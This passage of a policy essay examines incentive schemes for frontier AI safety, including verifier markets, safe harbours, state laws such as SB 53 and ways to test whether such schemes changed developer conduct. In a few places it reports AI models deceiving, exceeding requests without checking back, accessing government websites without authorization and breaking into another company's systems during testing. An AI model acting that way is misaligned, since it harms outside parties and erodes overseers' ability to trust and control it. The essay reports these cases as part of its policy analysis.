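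The government chooses the goal, and testing companies compete to find cheaper ways of reaching it. Hadfield and Clark expect this to attract investment in new testing methods that a public agency would be unlikely to develop.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make the market voluntary and offer developers the safe harbour as a reason to join. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss) when someone else caused the harm by misusing its model. Its verifier would audit it once a year and could withdraw the certificate. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. If an agent escaped from the developer's test environment and broke into another company's systems, that company could still sue.

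Ball compares AI to the telephone network, arguing that a victim of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also argues that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards, because most never reach trial and the rest depend on judges and juries without expertise in AI.

The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks. A phone company can't do much about fraud without listening to calls, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse criminal requests. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, which frontier AI is not. (Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that turned the proposal into model legislation.)

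### What legislators have done with it

California's SB 813 began close to Ball's version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified model. By June 2026 the bill was about a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on August 30 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*), and GovBuddy (2026) lists it as signed into law. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) summarizes it as a framework for independent safety assessments and doesn't mention immunity.

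Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law on May 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). Section 33 of the law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), sets up a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant must list the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each, and propose measures and targets. A verifier must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use.

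A developer can present its certificate as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the harm is one the state approved that verifier to check. The certificate doesn't give the developer immunity, and the developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the Senate removed a separate safe harbour program from the bill when it added the pilot.

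The strength of the protection affects how many developers will volunteer for certification. Suppose a developer faces claims worth $200 million a year, and certification, including the extra safeguards, would cost it $15 million a year. The chances of losing in court are invented.

| Protection | Chance of losing in court | Expected liability | Value of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 40% | $80 million | |
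| Certificate counts as evidence | 36% | $72 million | $8 million |
| Court presumes reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise | 20% | $40 million | $40 million |
| Full immunity | 0% | $0 | $80 million |

With these figures, the developer would not join a scheme like Connecticut's for the legal benefit alone. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 18 months after it starts. Lawsuits are slow, so courts will probably have considered few certificates by then.

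Virginia has told a state commission to study the model, according to AI Frontiers. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers. Verifiers would report to the government's AI testing center at least twice a year, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that favors mandatory federal verification. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

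In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom now favors compulsory checks for catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system, and voluntary checks for ordinary injuries and property damage.

### When developers choose and pay their verifier

Under most of these plans, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. AI Frontiers considers this the main flaw in the model. Suppose a strict verifier would require $50 million of safeguards and a lenient one $5 million for the same certificate. The developer saves $45 million by choosing the lenient verifier, and the strict one loses a customer.

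The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If five verifiers shared ten developers equally, a verifier that lost one customer would lose half its income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between verifiers will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies make a particular type of AI.

Ball's answer is to let the government revoke a negligent verifier's license, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. This would give developers a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lenient. But suppose the protection is worth $80 million a year, and there is a 10% chance each year that an accident by another of the verifier's customers leads to revocation. The expected loss is $8 million, far less than the $45 million saved. A government might also hesitate to strip protection from half the industry because of one company's accident.

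Hadfield and Clark write that a government would have to watch only five or ten verifiers instead of perhaps a thousand companies, and that verifiers would have a reason to expose cheating by their rivals. They warn that the model fails if the government neglects its oversight of the verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, credit rating agencies were protected by law from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act partly by noting that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. Hadfield and Clark use Boeing as a warning, because underfunded government oversight of its 737 MAX failed to prevent two fatal crashes.

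Research on other industries suggests that who pays a verifier can affect its judgments. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the bonds' issuers, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in 2012 that S&P had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's before the switch, and that the gap then disappeared. Competition for customers can also encourage leniency. Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that garages testing car emissions in New York were more likely to pass a car when they had more competitors nearby.

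The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

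The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment, payment or rechecking mattered most. Testing an AI model for a rare fault is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney twice. But a government could copy all these changes by collecting a fee from developers, assigning verifiers itself and retesting a sample of the models they certify.

### What to pay verifiers for

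If the government pays verifiers, it has to decide what to reward. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compare two payment rules in *Both Eyes Open*. A "bounty" pays a verifier only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every verifier, but the government takes it back from any verifier that misses unsafe conduct.

In their mathematical model, each verifier first decides whether to invest in good testing. A careful verifier catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns 1 unit less than a careless one before any government payment. A careless verifier catches nobody. Companies see which kind of verifier they face, then decide how safe to be. With a payment of 1.2 units, the verifiers' profits are:

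| How companies behave | Bounty: careful verifier | Bounty: careless verifier | Vigilant: careful verifier | Vigilant: careless verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful verifier | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The main result follows from the bottom row, where a careful verifier leads these companies to behave safely, so it has nobody to catch and never collects a bounty. Raising the bounty to 10 units would not change that row. With a vigilant payment, the careful verifier keeps its 1.2 units because it has missed nothing, while the careless one must return them.

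Companies behave this way because they are racing each other. In one of the paper's examples, an unsafe company develops AI 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of disaster. An unsafe company caught by a verifier must slow to half the safe speed. If the verifier is careless, the paper's formulas give a company with an unsafe rival a payoff of 30 for being unsafe and a loss of 1 for being safe. If the verifier is careful, the company earns 39 for being safe and at most about 25 for being unsafe.

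Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 verifiers and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, verifiers stopped investing in good tests, and companies acted as if there were no verifiers. With vigilant payments, many verifiers became careful in cases where companies would otherwise take more risk than society wanted.

Vigilant payments did not make every verifier careful. When companies are always safe, as in the top row, a careless verifier earns 1 unit more than a careful one. Verifiers may then become less careful, and unsafe companies can return. When companies are always unsafe, even careful verifiers miss too much for the investment to be worthwhile. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 units to change this, but a payment that large would also encourage strict checks where the risk is low, which would slow useful products for little benefit.

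The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), adds that combining bounties with vigilant payments makes the payments less effective. It also finds that vigilant payments help less when there are only about ten AI companies, roughly the number at the frontier.

For companies that adapt to their verifier, the vigilant payment $g$ has to satisfy

$$g > \frac{k}{1 - p^2}$$

where $k$ is the extra cost of being careful and $p$ is a careless verifier's chance of catching an unsafe company. In the example, $k = 1$ and $p = 0$, so any payment above 1 unit is enough. If careless verifiers caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33 units, because they would less often have to give it back.

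This result depends on the government discovering every miss. If it discovered only a fraction $q$ of them, a careless verifier in the example would keep an average of $1.2(1-q)$ units. A verifier would then earn more by being careful only if the government discovered more than 83% of misses. If the government discovered 50%, the payment would have to be above 2 units to make being careful more profitable. For catastrophic risks, a serious fault that a verifier missed could go years without harming anyone, so the government would have to look for misses itself.

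The model also assumes that companies are matched with verifiers rather than choosing their own. A $2 million payment for vigilance might not keep a verifier strict if a developer could save $45 million by switching to another verifier. The payment should therefore be combined with government assignment of verifiers, as in Gujarat.

### Letting insurers do the checking

AI Frontiers' alternative is compulsory insurance. Developers would still choose and pay whoever assessed them, but a lenient insurer would lose its own money, whereas a lenient verifier might lose nothing. If a poor assessment raised the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim by one percentage point, the insurer would lose an extra $10 million a year on average.

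Insurers lack data on AI risks, and CSIS reports that they also can't see whether the safeguards a customer describes exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop good ways to check this.

The two approaches could work together, with the insurer choosing and paying the verifier. The insurer would get the inspection it lacks, and the verifier would answer to a company that loses money when the verifier misses a fault. This would work less well for disasters that cost much more than the policy covers, since the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit.

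### Whether protection makes developers less careful

The main objection to a safe harbour is that developers will take less care if victims can't sue them. Supporters reply that it brings developers under oversight they could otherwise avoid. Which effect is larger depends on what the verifier requires and on how much developers already fear lawsuits.

In the earlier example of a $1 billion accident, a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would spend $40 million on prevention, for a total expected cost of $60 million.

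If a certificate required only $20 million of prevention and gave full immunity, this developer would get certified and cut its prevention spending from $40 million to $20 million. The chance of an accident would rise from 2% to 5%. To make the developer more careful, the certificate would have to require more than $40 million of prevention. But if it required more than $60 million, the developer would be better off without it.

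Suppose a developer expects victims to recover only a tenth of their losses. It spends nothing on prevention, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident, and expects to pay $10 million in damages. It would not spend $20 million on a certificate to avoid that liability. Immunity therefore appeals more to developers that are already careful because of the threat of lawsuits than to those that most need checking.

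Other benefits could persuade the second developer to join. If certification also earned it $15 million in extra profit from customers, joining would be worth the cost, and the chance of an accident would fall from 10% to 5%. Fathom relies partly on such benefits, including a market advantage and easier access to insurance. Developers may also pay extra to avoid the uncertainty of a jury trial.

Legislators can weaken the protection to preserve more deterrence. Ball suggests, for example, that full immunity could stop at $500 million of property damage. Above that, the court could presume that the developer took reasonable care, or the developer could have no protection. Connecticut's approach preserves even more deterrence, because a jury can hear about the certificate and still find the developer careless, but it gives developers the least reason to volunteer for certification.

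Compulsory verification avoids this trade-off for catastrophic risks, because the government doesn't have to bar victims' claims to persuade developers to join. If legislators offer immunity for smaller harms, they could require certified developers to pay into a compensation fund. Ball notes that a similar American program for vaccine injuries pays about 85% of its money to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary lawsuits.

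## Testing whether incentives changed what developers did

To credit an incentive scheme with making AI safer, an evaluator has to show that developers changed their conduct, that the scheme caused the change, and that the change reduced risk. Counting certificates, published frameworks or filed reports isn't enough, because a company can produce these documents without changing how it builds models.

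Suppose a law requires some developers to hire testers who try to steal their model weights, and the share of those developers that hire them rises from 40% to 80%. If the share also rose from 40% to 70% among developers the law doesn't cover, most of the increase would probably have happened anyway, and the law's effect would be about 10 percentage points. If the testers succeed as often as before, the weights are no safer yet.

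The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of risk, because a law that reduces incidents can also lead developers to report more of them. If developers had 100 incidents a year and reported 20% of them, a regulator would see 20. If a new law cut the number to 60 but raised the reporting rate to 50%, the regulator would see 30, and the industry would look more dangerous even though it had become safer.

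### Promises to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect model weights and help people recognize AI-generated images and sound. The commitments carried no penalties, so companies that broke them mainly risked their reputations.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers made each of the 480 judgments separately. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

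The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff at the end of 2024.

Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92.2%. Many earned those points only because they made no image or audio models, but the eight that made them still averaged 83.9%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits its breakdown, in which 11 companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.

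Wang and colleagues counted only information that the companies had published. A company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret would score zero, so the low security scores partly reflect how little companies disclosed. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

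The scores don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because the study has no scores from before 2023 or for companies that didn't sign. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies do that to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case signing required them to change less.

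### A year of SB 53

On January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' frameworks and checked whether developers disclosed the changes in their own accounts of each revision.

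Eight of the revisions came with such an account. The accounts did not fully identify 64% of the material changes, and they gave no hint of 30%. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model could speed up AI research, while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place.

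| | Before SB 53 took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with an account | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes in them | 153 | 239 |
| Share not fully identified | 60% | 67% |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% | 72% |

These figures provide no evidence that the law made developers more open about changes, but they don't rule it out. The margin of error on the 7-point rise would be about 10 points if every change were independent, and it should be wider because changes within one revision tend to be alike. Zhu makes no causal claim. AI models did much of the coding, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu.

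A developer can comply with SB 53 and still leave readers uninformed, because a justification for changing a framework need not list every change. The law could even encourage weaker frameworks, because it fines large developers for violating the frameworks they write. The share of changes that weakened frameworks fell slightly after the law took effect, but there were too few revisions to tell much about whether it had this effect.

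Having a framework also doesn't show that a company follows it. To find out, California has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise concludes that the law makes companies disclose their intentions but doesn't verify that they comply. A year without fines would therefore not show that companies had complied.

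The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it would be to calculate a compliance rate from outside. According to Fortune, the Midas Project says the model's high cybersecurity risk was enough to require extra safeguards, while OpenAI says they were required only if that risk was combined with long-range autonomy. An outsider would have to decide which reading of the requirement was correct before judging whether OpenAI had complied.

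*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. Singer and colleagues, who wrote it, want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's summary discusses implementing the law and gives no compliance rates.

An evaluator can't credit SB 53 with every disclosure made since it took effect. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 triggered none of the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed its models' role anyway and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

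### What employees say about regulation

A law can also change how much influence safety staff have inside a company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more routine, but practitioners often still lacked training and support from their organizations.

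Regulation can help employees get those resources. For example, a request for two more testers is stronger if a law will soon require the tests. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use "the signaling power of anticipated regulation" to encourage companies to build this capacity.

This evidence helps explain how a law could work, but not how large its effect is. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. People who do safety work may also overstate the value of rules that strengthen their position. If companies start responding to a law before it takes effect, comparing the months just before and after that date will miss part of the response.

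### Chip export controls and DeepSeek

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the controls gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to use computing power efficiently. Their main example is DeepSeek, which came close to the performance of frontier models at a much lower cost. Its models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of their parameters for each token, and they store a compressed version of the text they have already processed.

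Some details support this account. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the first export controls. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to reduce delays from those connections. They would have had less reason to do so with unrestricted chips.

But developers that export controls didn't affect also became more efficient. Google published a large mixture-of-experts model in 2021, before the controls began, and the French company Mistral released one in December 2023. Google has also cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Amodei argued in January 2025 that the cost of DeepSeek's V3 roughly fitted the existing trend of falling prices, although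 he supports export controls and his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek.

A study of how US chip export controls affected Chinese developers would do better to compare them with similar developers elsewhere. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, which gave developers everywhere a reason to work on language models. It would also help to look separately at methods that save what the controls made scarce, such as fast connections between chips. If the controls mattered, Chinese developers should have improved most at coping with slow connections. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so foreign companies can copy them, which would make the controls' effect look smaller than it was.

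Even clear evidence that developers responded to scarcity would not show that they became safer. Greater efficiency can increase risk by letting more companies afford to train a dangerous model, or by letting them train one below a compute threshold. To judge the controls as a safety measure, an evaluator would need to know whether they led Chinese developers to build less dangerous models or test their models more carefully.

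### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI clearly changed its conduct when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond the original request without checking back for directions.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back one large training run until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the new safeguards to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might cross a threshold in the company's framework. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization,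 and paused training of its most advanced models. On September 28, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1, the Associated Press reported.

Several causes could explain that decision.

| Possible cause | What fits | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had missed the company's bar. | A release standard that OpenAI wrote before it tested the model |
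| Law | California and the EU can fine developers for some safety failures. | Legal advice that releasing the model would break a specific duty |
| Reputation | The decision came after embarrassing incidents and just before a White House meeting. | An earlier model with similar results that OpenAI released when it faced less scrutiny |
| Liability | Outsiders could sue if the model harmed them by exceeding its instructions. | Estimates of possible damages in the papers for the release decision |
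| Product quality | Customers may not want an agent that deceives them. | Complaints from customers who tried the model early |

Internal policy has the most direct support, because it is the reason the company gave. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as seemingly unilateral, which is consistent with that reason. But a company would probably give that reason whatever its motives, and it may have raised its internal standards because it expected regulation or bad publicity.

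SB 53's fine of at most $1 million per violation is too small to explain why a developer would give up a major release. An EU fine could be large enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates the company's legal compliance from its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond what laws require. If the model had failed a standard that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, EU law would be less likely to be the direct cause of the decision to give up the release.

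The risk of being sued could have encouraged OpenAI either to release the model or to delay it. People harmed by the model might sue if OpenAI released it, but ten days earlier, subscribers had sued OpenAI and its rivals over an alleged agreement to slow down. The subscribers didn't object to a company delaying a model on its own, so their lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to show that it was acting alone.

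Researchers can't tell from one decision how much each cause contributed. They would need records of many release decisions, including each model's test results, the standard that applied and what else was happening at the time. The records would have to include models that companies released despite poor results, because if companies publicize only their delays, their standards will look stricter than they are.

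The effect of shelving GPT-6.1 on risk is also uncertain. Shelving a model protects customers from it, but a model can do harm before release, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did while still in testing. The effect therefore depends partly on what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 inside the company.

### Comparing companies near a threshold

Researchers can use legal thresholds to find out what a law caused. SB 53's main duties for large developers begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A company that earns $510 million is probably much like one that earns $490 million, except that it has more legal duties. If the companies just above the line do much more safety testing than those just below it, the law is a likely reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

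The method works only if companies can't easily choose which side of the threshold they fall on. Revenue is therefore a better measure than training compute, because a developer can stop a training run shortly before it reaches a threshold but would seldom turn away customers to keep its revenue below $500 million. The threshold must also trigger only one set of rules. If a tax or a reporting duty started at the same revenue, researchers couldn't tell which rule had changed what developers did.

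There are also too few frontier developers for this method. Researchers would need about 80 companies on each side of the threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share that run a test. They could apply the method to rules that bind downstream firms, which are far more numerous. But they would learn only how a law affects firms near the threshold, and it may affect a company as large as OpenAI differently.

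### Looking for models just below a threshold

When developers can choose which side of a threshold they are on, their choices can be evidence of whether the threshold changed their behavior. If they limit training to avoid legal duties that apply above a compute threshold, models should cluster just below it, with a gap just above.

A large number of models below $10^{26}$ FLOP doesn't prove that developers are limiting training compute to avoid a law, because better training methods would also let them use less. The invented figures below show the training compute of 40 models before the law and two ways it might change afterward.

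| Training compute, in units of $10^{26}$ FLOP | Before the law | Only efficiency improves | Developers only avoid the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Above 1.4 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total below 1.0** | **20** | **28** | **28** |

The number of models below the compute threshold rises from 20 to 28 whether efficiency improves or developers avoid the threshold. Better efficiency spreads models smoothly toward lower levels of compute, while avoidance leaves eight more models just below the threshold and eight fewer just above it.

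Anthropic's disclosure that many of its 2026 models took far less than $10^{26}$ FLOP doesn't show that it was avoiding SB 53. Better efficiency is a more natural explanation, since a developer that only wanted to stay below the threshold could have used almost that much compute. Researchers would need the figure for each model to check whether the models cluster just below the threshold.

A cluster could also come from accounting. A developer might train its model as planned but leave abandoned experiments or synthetic data out of its total to report $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Chen, Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem when studying Chinese tax cuts for research. Companies clustered just above the research spending needed to qualify, and their other administrative expenses dropped at the same point, which suggested they had relabeled some expenses as research. For compute, researchers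 could compare a developer's reported total with its chip-hours.

Measurement error would make it harder to see whether models cluster near a compute threshold. EU law accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, the EU threshold, could appear well above or below it. Researchers would also need to check that any cluster appeared after lawmakers announced the threshold, because developers may favor round numbers for other reasons.

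### Using laws that start at different times

The weight-security example compares companies that a law covers with companies that it doesn't, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but this doesn't guarantee that they would have continued to do so.

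California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When states adopt similar rules at different times, researchers can use states that have not yet acted as a comparison group, as they have for many American policies.

Comparing states with and without a law works badly for frontier developers because they usually sell the same model everywhere. If California's law leads a developer to test a model more carefully, people in Texas get the safer model too, so a comparison of the two states would find no effect even if the law had worked. New York's law might also appear to have no effect if developers had already changed their conduct because of California's.

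Researchers could instead study the differences between the laws. The Next Web reports that the New York and Illinois versions have stronger requirements than California's. If, when those requirements took effect, developers changed the practices they cover but not their other safety work, the new laws would be a likely cause. Comparing states would work better for downstream firms that operate in a single state, such as a hospital or a local insurer.

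### Assigning audits at random

Random assignment avoids many of these problems because chance alone decides which companies face a scheme. In the Gujarat experiment, which used random assignment, factories polluted less when the researchers assigned and paid their auditors. A government that licenses private verifiers could run a similar test by randomly selecting some developers to have a verifier assigned to them and letting the rest choose their own.

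A regulator could also vary how often developers expect inspections, for example by telling some that it would inspect 30% of their releases and others that it would inspect 60%. Kleven and colleagues tested a similar approach with tax audits in an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, published in 2011. They sent letters warning some people that the tax authority would certainly audit them and others that it would audit half of their group. People reported more income after a warning, and the increase was larger when an audit was certain.

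With so few developers, even a perfect experiment may prove little. There are only 20 ways to divide six developers into two groups of three. So even if assigning verifiers had no effect, there would be a 5% chance that all three developers with assigned verifiers would behave better than all three without. With ten developers in two groups of five, there are 252 ways to divide them, and the chance of an equally clear-cut result falls to 0.4%. Any overlap between the groups would make the evidence weaker.

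Zhu's data have the same limitation. Developers missed or only partly identified 70% of changes when they described a revision in prose, compared with 61% when they listed individual changes. Of the 56 ways to divide the eight revisions into groups of three and five, 13% would produce a gap that large by chance.

Assigning verifiers by release instead of by developer would provide more data. If a developer has six releases a year, a regulator could assign verifiers for three of them and let the developer choose its own for the rest. However, a strict audit of one release may lead the developer to improve the next, which would make the two kinds of audit look more alike. Developers may also object to unequal treatment. The regulator could reduce that problem by bringing all developers into the scheme within a year or two, in random order.

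### Choosing the measures in advance

An evaluator who starts collecting data after a scheme has begun usually has no good record of what developers did before. Developers also benefit from choosing the measure that makes them look best. The regulator should therefore publish its main measures, and how it will analyze them, before the scheme starts. It should begin collecting data at least a year before the start, or earlier if developers might respond as soon as legislators propose a law.

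Some of those data may already exist. SB 53 requires large developers to report regularly to the state on the risk of catastrophe from internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says these reports are quarterly and confidential. It warns that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check them, but describes the incentive to mislead as weak. If developers answered the same questions in every report, California could track each developer's answers over time and check some of them itself.

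The regulator should also keep at least one measure that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose developers earn a tax credit when their models resist a published set of attacks, and the share of attacks resisted rises from 70% to 90%. If the share also rises from 70% to 88% on secret attacks of the same kind, the models have probably become safer. If it rises only to 72%, most of the gain came from preparing for the published test.

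Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months on what they did to keep each voluntary promise, including what they changed because of it. This would help separate new safety work from work already planned. But a company has an incentive to attribute planned work to the promise, so it should record its existing plans before it signs.

### Experiments with simulated races

Simulations can compare incentive schemes before any real developer faces one. Bova and colleagues simulated companies and verifiers, and changed how the government paid verifiers while keeping everything else the same, so they know that the payment rule caused the difference in their results. Researchers can seldom be this sure of the cause with real companies. But the result depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that companies tend to copy more successful rivals.

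Simulations are most useful for finding out which facts a regulator needs to know. In Jensen and colleagues' model of an AI race, a tax on computing power can make disasters more or less likely, depending on how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. Simulations can't determine how much harder it is, so a regulator would have to measure it, perhaps by recording how much safety work developers need to bring successive models up to the same standard.

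A laboratory experiment could test some assumptions about behavior. Volunteers might play companies in a race where taking risks brings a prize sooner but can wipe out everyone's earnings. Researchers would randomly assign groups to different rules, such as a fine or a reward for safe players, or to no rule, and pay players according to the result. They could also check the assumption that players copy more successful rivals.

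Such an experiment would provide better evidence about which rule works best in that game than about how large a fine OpenAI should face. A volunteer might lose $20, while an executive has billions of dollars of investment to protect, and companies make decisions through boards, lawyers and many employees. The organizer can also see every unsafe choice, which a regulator can't. To make the game more realistic, the organizer could hide some choices and let players spend money on appearing safe instead of on safety.
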